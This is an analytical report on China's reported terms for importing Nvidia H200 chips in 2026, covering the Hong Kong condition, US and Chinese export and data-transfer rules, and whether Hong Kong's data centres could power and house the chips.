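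Under that law, the commerce ministry ordinarily works with other departments to publish a catalogue of restricted goods. Their importers then apply for a quota or a licence, which customs officers check at the border. None of the reports from July or August mentions a catalogue entry for the H200. The reported decision also comes from the planning commission, although the commerce ministry is the usual authority for import licences.

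Beijing may once have intended something closer to the ordinary procedure. In January, Nikkei Asia reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the central government was drafting rules on the total volume of advanced AI chips that Chinese companies could buy from foreign makers. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). A total of under 200,000 would fit such rules. But no published text has come to light, and according to the July report, officials told companies about the plan directly.

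The NDRC may be able to make companies comply without a trade rule. It oversees large investment projects in China and helps review their energy use, and both powers apply to data centres. A company that expects to need the commission's consent for its next data centre has a good reason to follow its wishes about chips. This is an inference from the NDRC's general powers, and the reports do not name any power it used here.

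The difference between a licence and an informal approval matters in practice to the buyer. China's Administrative Licensing Law requires an agency handling a formal licence to decide within a set time and give written reasons for a refusal, which the applicant can then challenge. A company that hears informally that its purchase is unwelcome has little to appeal against. The term "import licence", used in headlines such as *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), therefore overstates the formality of the process the sources describe.

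### "Wants", "can" and "must"

Press accounts of the Hong Kong condition draw on the same Financial Times report but differ considerably in how strict they make it sound. Reuters (2026) wrote that Beijing "wants" companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland and that regulators have told them they "can" ship it to Hong Kong and use it there. Goel also uses both words, and Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* uses "wants". Three newsrooms are unlikely to have chosen the same verb by chance, so "wants" is almost certainly the Financial Times's own word.

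Other outlets described the condition in stricter terms. Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that most licensed chips "must stay in Hong Kong", but used "wants" in the article itself. James, writing for the same site two days later, used "must" again in the summary line. TechRepublic and The Next Web both wrote that Beijing had "instructed" companies, and The Asia Business Daily wrote that the government "requires" it. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* went furthest, claiming that the processors "can only be used in Hong Kong". These outlets do not attribute the stricter wording to any source of their own, so it should not count as further evidence of a stricter condition.

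BGR's version also contradicts the report it describes, because the Financial Times reported that Beijing was letting small batches into the mainland. Reuters made a smaller error in the other direction by leaving out "most", which makes the condition seem to cover every chip.

As the Financial Times worded it, Beijing would prefer that most of the chips stay outside the mainland and does not object if companies run them in Hong Kong, which is weaker than ordering companies to install them there. Nobody has reported that a company must put chips in Hong Kong to qualify for a mainland batch, or that it faces a penalty if it leaves the rest of its American allowance unused. It is unclear from the reports whether Beijing would accept other places outside the mainland, such as Singapore.

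The milder wording may not leave companies much more freedom in practice. Suppose a company has a US licence for 75,000 chips and Beijing's approval to bring in 10,000. It can use the other 65,000 outside the mainland, wait for another approval, or not buy them. Beijing can keep those chips out by withholding approval, without issuing an order about Hong Kong.

At least one person close to the matter seems to have understood the condition as a real restriction rather than a suggestion. This person told the Financial Times that everyone needed the chips but struggled to find a way to use them in Hong Kong, where space and power are short. TechRepublic quotes the source as adding, "The hope is for the control to loosen up gradually." The remark also suggests that some buyers expected the condition to be temporary.

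Still, the evidence for the Hong Kong condition comes only from the Financial Times. The South China Morning Post's source in July corroborated the plan for limited purchases but is not reported to have mentioned Hong Kong. In November, Reuters described a large stock of H200s in the city as awaiting shipment to the mainland and did not mention any guidance to use them in Hong Kong. This does not refute the Financial Times, since companies could have permission to run the chips in Hong Kong but prefer to wait for shipment. The evidence supports saying that Beijing reportedly wanted most of the chips kept out of the mainland and allowed their use in Hong Kong, but not that the chips had to stay there.

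### Did the first 20,000 reach the mainland?

The Next Web raised a more basic doubt by reporting in its headline that the H200 was reaching Chinese buyers, "though maybe not mainland China". The article offers no evidence that the 20,000 chips stopped in Hong Kong. It describes the deliveries, then Beijing's wish to keep hardware outside the mainland, and seems to apply that wish to the chips already delivered.

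The Financial Times explicitly reported that the chips had entered mainland China. According to *Sources*, the news aggregator Techmeme's summary of Zijing Wu's story, ByteDance and Tencent received the chips "at their mainland China facilities". Reuters and Engadget understood the report the same way.

Three people gave Reuters a similar account in November, saying that China had allowed some H200s to enter in recent months, according to AsiaOne. One of them said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which matches the August figure and suggests that a few more companies had received their batches by then. All three said that Beijing had not yet approved large-volume imports.

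The first 20,000 chips very probably did reach the mainland, though the evidence is fairly good rather than conclusive. Reuters and the Financial Times each reported from their own sources that chips had entered the mainland, and The Next Web had no sources for its doubt. However, Reuters and the Financial Times may have spoken to some of the same people, and only one of Reuters' three sources gave the figure of 10,000. Reuters also reported that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, so some H200s on the mainland may not have gone through the NDRC.

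### The terms and their sources

The table gives the number of people each outlet cited for its whole report, so a single term may depend on only one of those people.

| Reported term | Source | People cited | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected large AI companies may buy limited numbers | The Information; Feng | Two; one | None; the embassy restated China's general position |
| The total may be under 200,000 chips | The Information | Two | None |
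| About 10,000 chips for each of the first companies | Financial Times; Reuters, in AsiaOne | Two; three, one of whom gave the figure | None |
| H200s for training, Chinese chips for inference | The Information | Two | None |
| Public data only | The Information, quoted by Trivium China | Two | None |
| Most licensed chips outside the mainland, with use in Hong Kong allowed | Financial Times | Two | None |
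| Separate NDRC approval for each purchase | Financial Times | Two | None; the NDRC did not answer Reuters in November |

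## What changes when a chip stays in Hong Kong?

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a buyer needs a US export licence whether an H200 is going to Hong Kong or the mainland. Chinese customs rules treat Hong Kong as outside the mainland. Mainland customs officers, who stopped the H200 in January, therefore have no authority over a chip in Hong Kong until someone tries to take it across the boundary to neighbouring Shenzhen.

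### Two borders

Hong Kong has been a special administrative region of China since 1997. The Basic Law, a Chinese statute, serves as its constitution. Article 116 states that the region "shall be a separate customs territory" (China Daily, *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*, 2016). Article 114 makes the city a free port with no tariffs unless the law provides for them, and Article 115 commits it to the free movement of goods. Hong Kong is also a member of the World Trade Organization and the World Customs Organization in its own right, as HKETO Washington (2018), the city's trade office in the US capital, notes.

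Goods going from Hong Kong to Shenzhen pass through mainland customs, much as goods from Japan do. A chip that stays in Hong Kong does not go through mainland customs. Its owner can store it, install it in a server or send it abroad again, subject to Hong Kong's rules and the US licence.

American export law also used to treat Hong Kong and the mainland separately. Hong Kong had its own entry in the chart showing which destinations need a licence, and it qualified for some exceptions that the mainland did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended this on 23 December 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The bureau's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) states that "Hong Kong will be treated the same as China under the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau argued that the US government could no longer distinguish exports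 of controlled goods to Hong Kong from exports to the rest of China. It kept a few references to Hong Kong in the regulations because the city still runs its own customs and export control systems.

A Chinese company therefore can't buy more H200s under American rules by keeping some in Hong Kong. If its licence covers 75,000 chips, those in Hong Kong count towards that limit just as those in Beijing do. They should also count towards the 50% cap on exports to China and Macau.

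One of the differences that survived in 2020 affects Beijing's control. For some exports to the mainland, the American licence application must include an end-user statement from the Chinese government, so Beijing can hold up a sale before the chips leave the United States. It lacks that option for Hong Kong because the 2020 rule exempts those applications, although BIS may still ask for such a document case by case. None of the press reports mentions these statements, so it is unclear whether they played any part in the H200 sales.

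If a company later wants to move an H200 from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, it would be importing the chip under Beijing's rules, and mainland customs officers could refuse it. BIS treats Hong Kong and the mainland as one country, so the move probably does not need a new export licence if the owner and use stay the same, unless the original licence ties the chip to a particular site. Chips waiting in Hong Kong could therefore enter the mainland fairly quickly once Beijing agreed.

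### Hong Kong's usual part in the chip trade

Chips have long reached mainland factories through Hong Kong. Distributors keep stock in the city, where they pay no tariff, and ship it to customers in Guangdong and beyond as needed. Hong Kong handled more than half of China's chip imports between January and May 2026, about $124 billion worth, according to The Next Web, which gives no source for the figure.

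The H200 would add little to this trade. At about $27,000 per chip, the first 20,000 H200s cost some $540 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the trade in those five months. Even the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington had approved by May, some of them AMD's, would come to about $24 billion at the same price, slightly less than Hong Kong handled in an average month.

The trade figures are good evidence that Hong Kong's freight companies can receive and store H200s, but they don't show whether the city can run them. Most of the $124 billion presumably consisted of chips passing through on their way to the mainland, where manufacturers built them into phones, computers and other goods. Using H200s in Hong Kong means installing them there for years, and the city's data centres are short of space and power.

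### Using a Hong Kong cluster from the mainland

A company's engineers do not need to be near its chips. Technicians in Hong Kong would install the servers and replace failed parts, while a team in Beijing or Shenzhen does the rest of the work over a network connection. A large company would normally lease a private line for this from one of the state-owned telecoms carriers that run the mainland's international links.

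The team first has to get its training data to Hong Kong. A large text collection of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line would move in about 13 hours. Video files are much larger. Moving 10 petabytes of video over the same line would take three months, so a company would lease more capacity or send hard drives. Chinese companies have reportedly sent drives to other places, and Tom's Hardware mentions people carrying suitcases full of them abroad to train models on rented servers.

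The engineers then upload their program, test it on a few chips and start the full run. They monitor it remotely through a small stream of data, such as the model's error rate and the chips' temperature, and restart the program when something breaks. The cluster periodically saves the model's state, and these large files can stay in Hong Kong. At the end, the team downloads the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which the same line could carry in under half an hour.

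Distance from the mainland matters little because the heavy traffic runs between the chips. After each batch of data, usually every few seconds, the chips have to combine their results before they can continue. They do this inside the Hong Kong data centre, over cables far faster than any line to the mainland.

For the same reason, a company can't easily combine its chips in Hong Kong with those on the mainland. If two halves of a cluster trained a trillion-parameter model together in the ordinary way, they would have to exchange about two terabytes after every batch. At 10 gigabits per second, a step that should take seconds would take almost half an hour. Researchers have developed methods that synchronise distant sites less often, but these complicate the training and may make it less efficient. A company with 10,000 H200s on the mainland and 65,000 in Hong Kong would therefore have two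 clusters, each suited to its own projects, rather than one cluster of 75,000.

Inference is more sensitive to distance, since every user request has to travel to the chip and the answer has to travel back. Beijing is about 2,000 kilometres from Hong Kong. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so the round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds, and perhaps 40 on real routes. An H200 running a 70-billion-parameter model in the simplest way needs about 29 milliseconds to generate each fragment of its answer. The round trip therefore adds about as much time as generating one or two fragments, and only once per answer, because the fragments arrive in a stream.

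Somebody typing to a chatbot would not notice this delay. For a software agent that sends 50 requests, each waiting for the last, it adds up to only about two seconds. It is a more serious problem for services that must respond almost instantly, such as voice conversation or choosing the next video in a feed. The distance hardly matters for users in Shenzhen. Hong Kong is a poor place to serve mainland users mainly because of the law on data.

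### Sending data out of the mainland

The mainland's data laws restrict transfers to places 境外 ("outside the border"), a term regulators apply to Hong Kong. Under these laws, a file that a company sends from Shenzhen to its own server in Hong Kong has left the mainland.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, set the current thresholds in March 2024. A company must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. It needs the same assessment to export personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information, such as medical or financial records, on more than 10,000. Below those levels, most companies can use a standard contract or a certification instead, and the smallest transfers of ordinary personal information are exempt.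 Operators of critical infrastructure face tighter rules.

These thresholds are a serious obstacle to running a popular chatbot for mainland users from Hong Kong. Every question would cross the border, often with personal details in it, and a service with tens of millions of users would soon send out data on more than a million people. The company would then need the regulator's consent, which could take months and might not come. Serving users abroad from Hong Kong is simpler because their data starts outside the mainland.

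Training on public text faces fewer difficulties. Web pages contain many names and addresses, so the rules on personal information may still apply to a collection assembled on the mainland. But a company can also gather public pages directly from Hong Kong, without exporting data from the mainland. The limit to public data that The Information reported in July would fit this arrangement, though it isn't known whether officials had Hong Kong in mind when they proposed it.

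Tencent has a slight advantage over ByteDance and Alibaba in sending personal information to Hong Kong. Since December 2023, companies in nine Guangdong cities, including Tencent's home city of Shenzhen, have been able to use a simplified contract for these transfers. The contract does not cover important data, and the recipient may not pass the information on outside the region. ByteDance is based in Beijing and Alibaba in Hangzhou, both outside the nine cities.

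### Does the October draft count Hong Kong as abroad?

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI technology. The controls could affect the models that companies send to Hong Kong, but they would not restrict the chips, because an H200 in Hong Kong is American hardware that never entered the mainland.

China already sorts technology exports into three classes (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for anything else. The October notice from the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry would add 40 technologies to the first two classes, including 23 that concern AI.

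The draft would restrict any large model that met one of several tests, according to 荣's article in the magazine 南风窗, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). The tests include using at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service would also be restricted, and those trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be prohibited. Technology that is already public, such as through an open-source release, would be exempt.

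The notice does not mention Hong Kong, but it almost certainly treats the city as outside the border. It is based on 国务院's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), the State Council's regulations on technology trade, which define an export as a transfer from 境内 (inside the border) to 境外 (outside it). In its translation of a separate Chinese regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses, CSET, the Georgetown research centre, explains that 境内 means only the mainland and that the regulation covers transfers from there to Hong Kong. The Foreign Trade Law, the statute behind both the technology trade regulations and the notice, has long excluded the country's separate customs territories. Under the notice, exporters are also asked to register the destination "country or region", which could include Hong Kong. This evidence is weaker than an explicit definition would be, but nothing contradicts it.

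Treating Hong Kong as outside the border would not necessarily block much. Answering reporters in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences and similar relief for several kinds of export, including technology for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves outside the border. The ministry describes this as close to 即报即出 (export as soon as the company has declared the technology). A restricted model that a company installs on its own cloud overseas could get the same treatment.

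The wording is unclear about companies that rent space in somebody else's data centre. If ByteDance put its own H200s into a building owned by a Hong Kong operator, it would run the computers but would not have built the centre. It is uncertain whether officials would call that self-built. Their answer would affect many companies, because renting space is much quicker than putting up a building.

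Whether the export controls apply also depends on where the company creates the model. If engineers build a new model from scratch in Hong Kong, no finished model leaves the mainland, although some of the methods behind it might count as listed technology. The controls do not cover downloading the result to Beijing, because that is a transfer into the mainland. They would apply if the engineers sent a restricted model from the mainland to Hong Kong for further training or to serve users there. According to 新华网, letting foreign customers query a restricted model over the internet would not count as exporting it.

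A large Hong Kong cluster could quickly reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If the chips achieved 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 10,000 H200s would take about 146 days, and 65,000 would take a little over three weeks. So the biggest H200 clusters outside the mainland would be the most likely to produce models that the draft restricts, if companies could find the electricity to run them.

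The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but its registration requirement applied immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including exports already under way. The requirement covers transferring ownership to a party outside the border, licensing mainland technology for use there, and a change of ownership or control to an outside party. A mainland parent that licenses its software to a Hong Kong subsidiary seems to have to register. It is less clear that a parent must do so if it only runs its own software on its own Hong Kong servers.

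Chinese lawyers have struggled with a similar ambiguity before. In *浅析我国的技术出口管理制度* (2020), the law firm Han Kun wrote that practitioners generally took a technology export to mean a transfer from a Chinese party to a foreign one, but that the text could also cover any technology developed on the mainland that left it. Under the first reading, a Chinese company using its own servers in Hong Kong would export nothing. The ministry's answers in October favour the second reading, because the test they set is whether restricted technology moves from inside the border to outside it. The offer of automatic licences for Chinese companies' own computing centres would also make little sense if transfers to those centres did not count as exports.

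### What the American rules add

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, clarified that a licence is needed to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or Macau, wherever the company is located. The same applies to the other countries under a US arms embargo.

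BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of worldwide chip controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS answered that it had not. A spokesperson told the business site Quartz the same, according to Tolomia (2026). The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

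US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a chip going there needed a licence whatever BIS decided about companies abroad. The Next Web is therefore mistaken in describing the BIS clarification as closing a loophole that a Hong Kong data centre would otherwise open. The guidance matters for places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where a Chinese company's subsidiary might otherwise have bought advanced chips without a licence and let its parent use them remotely. Even if Beijing accepted such places as alternatives to Hong Kong, the company would still need Washington's permission to send its H200s there.

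A licence for the mainland may not cover Hong Kong. The exporter has to describe the site's security to BIS, so a company that planned to install its chips in a mainland data centre might have to go back to BIS before installing them in Hong Kong instead. There is no report of how BIS has handled such changes.

Chips kept in Hong Kong need not be imported into the mainland, because the city sits outside the mainland's customs border. TechRepublic writes that mainland engineers can therefore legally use clusters there, but under US law that depends on the licence and on the January rule's limits on remote users. Employees of the licensed company should have no difficulty, but partners or customers might. Whether these people are in Hong Kong or Beijing makes no obvious difference, since BIS counts both as China.

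Rented computing is harder for Washington to control because export controls were designed mainly for goods that move, and renting time on a chip moves nothing physical. BIS is reviewing how Chinese companies rent access to hardware they are not allowed to own, The Next Web reports. Nvidia has also become more careful, and in July it cut more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers. The BIS review appears to be aimed at chips more powerful than the H200, which Chinese companies may buy with a licence. But if BIS wrote new limits on remote use to cover every advanced chip, they could reach Hong Kong too. Companies would then have to weigh that risk before installing H200s there, because they might not be able to move the chips to the mainland.

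## Could Hong Kong run the chips?

Hong Kong probably had enough free data-centre space in August 2026 to run one company's batch of 10,000 H200s, but not several companies' full American allowances. A Tom's Hardware headline that month said the city "can't power them", without giving a number of chips. That is true for hundreds of thousands of chips, but not for a single batch. Hong Kong's utilities can generate or import far more electricity than one batch needs. The tighter limit is the supply of buildings with spare power and cooling.

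### How much power the chips need

An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. The server also has to power ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for its own eight-chip server, the DGX H200, or about 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Servers from Lenovo and other makers may differ a little.

A cluster also needs switches to link the servers, and storage for the data. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a guide for clusters of the older H100, covers a server with the same 10.2-kilowatt maximum. Its example cluster of 127 servers and 1,016 chips draws 1.44 megawatts at peak, or about 1.42 kilowatts per chip. The servers account for about 90% of that total. The total is the IT load, which excludes power for cooling and other overheads.

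Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total power divided by its IT load, measures the overheads. The table below assumes a PUE of 1.25, based on Sandy Ridge, a large data-centre site under construction near the border with Shenzhen. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Hong Kong* lists a designed IT capacity of 240 megawatts there, and the site will need up to 300 megawatts from the grid, according to METROHK's *中電主席：北都電網骨幹成形 明年中供電沙嶺* (2026). Older buildings probably have a higher PUE in Hong Kong's hot and humid climate. At a PUE of 1.5, the totals in the last column would be a fifth higher.

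| H200s | Eight-chip servers | Servers alone | IT load, with switches and storage | Total, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 13 MW | 14 MW | 18 MW |
| 75,000 | 9,375 | 96 MW | 106 MW | 133 MW |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 128 MW | 142 MW | 177 MW |
| 600,000 | 75,000 | 765 MW | 852 MW | 1,065 MW |

The first row shows the size of the batches ByteDance and Tencent received. The next two show the competing figures for one company's American allowance. The last shows the stock that was in Hong Kong in November, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

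These are maximum figures, but a data centre has to plan for them because, according to Nvidia's guide, the servers run at or near their peak continuously when they do AI work. A company short of power could configure its H200s to draw less than 700 watts each, but this would slow them down. A limit of 500 watts per chip would save only 1.6 kilowatts per server, about 16%.

### What the 581 megawatts measures

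TechRepublic, citing Tom's Hardware, put Hong Kong's installed data-centre capacity at about 581 megawatts. The number almost certainly comes from a March 2026 publication by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Hits Record 19.4GW in 2025*, which describes the market at the end of 2025.

The firm's figure of 581 megawatts for Hong Kong's "operational capacity" probably excludes cooling, because the firm describes the same 768 megawatts in Mumbai as both operational capacity and operational IT load. The IT load in the table is therefore the right comparison. One company's 75,000 chips would use 18% of the city's installed capacity, and 600,000 chips would need 147%.

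Other customers occupy most of that capacity. Cushman & Wakefield put vacancy at 19.1% in Hong Kong's colocation centres, which rent out space and power to other companies. If that rate held across all 581 megawatts, about 111 megawatts would be free, enough for some 78,000 H200s.

That estimate is probably too high, because the 581 megawatts may include data centres that companies run for their own use, which the vacancy rate doesn't cover. GlobeNewswire's *Hong Kong Existing & Upcoming Data Center Portfolio Database 2025* (2025), an announcement for a commercial database, lists 54 existing colocation sites, which are expected to offer over 400 megawatts by 2026. At a vacancy rate of 19.1%, about 76 megawatts would be free, enough for 54,000 H200s.

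Hong Kong had a lot of vacant data-centre space by regional standards. Of the nine main markets that Cushman & Wakefield compared, only Jakarta had a higher vacancy rate. Tokyo's was 5.6% and Singapore's 4.9%. Developers in Hong Kong had built data centres faster than demand grew. CBRE, another property firm, found that the slowing Chinese economy had held back mainland companies, the main tenants, according to PRC Magazine's *Hong Kong's data centre market continues to attract occupiers*. Knight Frank still described demand for data-centre leases as low in its outlook for 2026.

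Demand then picked up. In June, CBRE's *Asia Pacific Data Centre Investment Hits Record High* (2026) reported stronger leasing by cloud providers, mainland technology companies and banks, and predicted that vacancy would gradually fall over the next 12 to 18 months. So less space may have been free by August than at the start of the year. Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026) put regional vacancy at 10.3%, down from 10.9%, but did not update the figure for Hong Kong.

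Vacancy figures also exclude power that tenants rent but don't use. CLP Power, the larger of the city's two electricity companies, sold 17,038 gigawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, of which 7.1% went to data centres, according to The Standard's *CLP first half net profit climbs to nearly HK6b*. Data centres therefore drew an average of about 280 megawatts, including cooling. At a PUE of 1.25, the computers drew about 220 megawatts, well under half of the 581 megawatts installed.

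The true gap is smaller, because this leaves out data centres on Hong Kong Island, which buy from the other company, HK Electric. Part of the gap is also deliberate, since tenants reserve power for busy periods and future growth. Still, a company that already rents space in Hong Kong might fit some H200s within its existing contract. The local market now depends on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as customers, according to China Money Network's *Hong Kong's Path to Data Center Dominance Faces $2.6 Billion Financing Test* (2026).

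### Why free space may not suit an H200

A data centre supplies power and cold air to each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Most traditional colocation centres can support only 10 to 12 kilowatts per rack, according to *NVIDIA HGX Platform* (2025), a guide by the technology company IntuitionLabs. A single H200 server uses nearly all of that. The guide gives no separate figure for Hong Kong.

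Nvidia recommends four servers per rack (40.8 kilowatts) for the equivalent H100 machine, but also describes layouts with one or two. For the H200, Nvidia (2025) shows an example with more than 25 kilowatts per rack and says customers can adjust it to their building. An older centre can therefore run H200s, but it needs far more floor space. At four servers per rack, 10,000 chips fill about 313 racks, compared with 1,250 at one server per rack.

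The American company Equinix planned to open its newest Hong Kong data centre, a 17-floor building in Tsuen Wan called HK6, with 1,000 racks and to expand to 3,550, according to JLL, a property firm. At one eight-chip server per rack, a batch of 10,000 H200s would need 1,250 racks, more than the building's planned opening capacity. A full allowance of 75,000 would need 9,375 racks, more than two and a half times the building's planned final capacity.

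Spreading servers out also makes them harder to connect. Nvidia's H100 design limits each cable in the fast network between servers to 50 metres. In a tall, narrow Hong Kong building, 1,250 racks would probably take up several floors, and some cables would exceed that length. Engineers can use longer-reach optical links, but Nvidia warns that changing its layout without its advice can cause serious performance problems.

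Cooling limits how tightly an operator can pack the racks. The H100 and H200 servers are air-cooled, and Nvidia's guide specifies at least 4.4 cubic metres of air per minute for each kilowatt. A rack with four servers needs about 180 cubic metres a minute. To run four servers per rack, an operator whose fans and chillers can handle only a quarter of that would have to rebuild the cooling system, and probably the power supply to each rack too.

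The H200's age makes it a better fit for Hong Kong's existing data centres. One of Nvidia's newer systems, the GB200 NVL72, draws 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack and requires liquid cooling, according to IntuitionLabs. Few older buildings could support that.

Some of the city's space is also modern. Equinix has opened HK6, a data centre with liquid cooling for AI work, according to Telecompaper's *Equinix opens AI-ready data centre in Hong Kong*. JLL counted more than 150 megawatts of IT load in buildings completed between 2022 and 2025, according to PRC Magazine's *Global data centre sector to nearly double to 200GW*. That is about a quarter of the installed total. CBRE describes a widening gap between these buildings and older ones, which some tenants now use only as a stopgap.

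There is no public figure for how much of the vacant space is in modern buildings. If half of the vacant space could take H200s without major work, Hong Kong had room for roughly 27,000 to 39,000 of them at the end of 2025. The half is a guess, but a company looking for space for its chips would have to make a similar discount.

### Is the grid short of power?

CLP Power is the only electricity supplier to Kowloon, the New Territories and most of the outlying islands, where most of the large data centres are. Its parent group, CLP, reports that it sold 35,760 gigawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 4,080 megawatts. One company's 75,000 H200s, with cooling, would add about 3% to that average. A batch of 10,000 would add less than half a per cent, and 600,000 would add 26%. Such a load would be hardest to supply on summer afternoons, when air conditioning across the city and the data centres'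 own chillers need the most power.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *For Hong Kong to succeed in AI, energy cannot be an afterthought*, think the city's ageing grid is already under strain. They point out that Hong Kong has used more electricity than it produces since 1994 and imports some from the Daya Bay nuclear plant in Guangdong. They suggest putting computing centres in mainland cities with more energy to spare, such as Huizhou and Jiangmen. That may be good advice in general, but it would not help with H200s that Beijing wants outside the mainland. Hong Kong's reliance on imports also doesn't mean it is short of power, as long as the imports are dependable.

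CLP says it has enough power. Its chief executive, Chiang Tung-keung, said in September that it could support another three or four sites the size of Sandy Ridge over the next ten years, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港沙嶺數據園區建設爭取明年年中分階段投入運作* (2026). At 300 megawatts each, those sites would use 900 to 1,200 megawatts. Running the reported stock of 600,000 H200s would take most or all of that, and the power would be needed at once rather than over ten years.

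CLP has a commercial reason to be confident, since Hong Kong ties its permitted profits to how much it invests, and new data centres justify new investment. In its 2026 interim report, CLP urged "timely investments to strengthen the power system" for major developments. But the government has accepted at least part of CLP's case. On 3 December 2026 it raised the ceiling on the company's capital spending for 2024 to 2028 by HK$1.3 billion, to HK$54.2 billion, according to the official *中電發展計劃總資本開支估算調高* (2026). The reasons included new data centres and faster development of the Northern Metropolis, the area near the Shenzhen border that includes Sandy Ridge.

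Getting the electricity to a building takes longer. A large data centre may need its own substation, and the utility must find a site, obtain permits and lay cables through crowded streets. CLP's plans include substations to supply 18 data centres in the Northern Metropolis. RTHK's *CLP profit rises 6.6pc to HK$6b in first half* (2026) reports that eight of the "facilities" are ready, but it is unclear whether this means the substations or the data centres.

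Such delays are an old complaint in Hong Kong. Cushman & Wakefield's *Ranks the third most attractive data center location in APAC* (2021) recommended shortening the gap between power works and the completion of data centres, and speeding up official approvals. In December 2026, CLP's chair, Betty Yuen, was still hoping for better approval procedures, though she said supply in the Northern Metropolis was not a problem, according to METROHK.

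### Sandy Ridge and other new sites

Sandy Ridge is the only planned site that could hold all the H200s the US allows one company to buy. It would have 240 megawatts of power for IT equipment, enough to run about 169,000 H200s, which would cover two companies with 75,000 each. The mainland developer Range Intelligent Computing broke ground in March 2026 and plans around 250,000 square metres of floor space.

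The planned opening is now more than a year earlier than previously expected. The first delivery was due in late 2028, according to Blackridge Research, and CBRE expected operations to start in 2029. In September, CLP and Range's Hong Kong company announced that they aim to open in phases from mid-2027. A task force of 16 government bureaus and departments is speeding up the approvals, according to Hong Kong China News Agency. The companies didn't announce the first phase's capacity, so mid-2027 is the earliest date for running some of the 169,000 chips, but not all of them.

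Financing could still delay the project. Range was the only bidder for the land, and in September it was seeking about HK$20 billion in loans, which would be one of the city's largest loan deals of the year. China Money Network reports that bankers had doubts about its ability to repay and its plans for the site. If construction goes to plan, the H200 will be more than three years old when the first halls open, and a company might prefer to install newer chips if Washington and Beijing allowed it.

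Other projects will add space. At the end of 2025, Cushman & Wakefield counted 161 megawatts under construction in Hong Kong and another 510 planned. JLL expects about 4.8 million square feet of new data centres between 2026 and 2029, more than half of it at Sandy Ridge. At the power density of buildings completed since 2022, that area would support about 400 megawatts. Hong Kong aims to have more than 1,100 megawatts in operation by 2030, according to China Money Network, but banks and foreign cloud providers will want much of it.

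Hong Kong has little experience with AI clusters as large as these. Its best-known public cluster is the AI Supercomputing Centre at Cyberport, a government-owned technology park on Hong Kong Island. Cyberport planned the centre for 3,000 petaflops, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. An H200 performs about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers, the format usually assumed in such totals, so the planned capacity equals about 3,000 H200s. A single batch of 10,000 H200s would have more than three times that capacity. The Hong Kong Science Park and the AI company SenseTime plan a centre of 40,000 petaflops, or about 40,000 H200s, by 2030 (Jiang, 2026, *Hong Kong Science Park, SenseTime partner to build home-grown AI data centre*).

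There is little evidence that the Hong Kong condition has led anyone to build or lease. Sandy Ridge is aimed at large Chinese cloud companies, and its schedule moved up within weeks of the Financial Times report. But construction began five months before the report, and the Hong Kong government had its own reasons to hurry, having made AI central to its first five-year plan. No known report since August names a company that has leased space in the city for H200s.

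### How many is too many?

One batch of 10,000 H200s needs 14 megawatts of IT load, between 13% and 19% of the data-centre capacity that was free in Hong Kong at the end of 2025. A company could probably find this within a few months, though it might have to use an older building or split the chips between two sites. Two or three companies could do the same. At this scale, cost may matter more than power. JLL thinks Hong Kong's expensive land and electricity make it a poor place to train AI models, which is what Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use their H200s for.

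A full allowance is much harder. The 106 megawatts for 75,000 chips would take nearly all the free space on the higher estimate and exceed the lower one. The company would have to outbid every other tenant for scattered floors, many unsuitable, and would end up with several small clusters. An allowance of 100,000 chips would exceed both estimates. So for one company with a full allowance, the claim that Hong Kong can't power the chips was true in practice in 2026. It may stop being true in 2027 or 2028 if Sandy Ridge opens on time.

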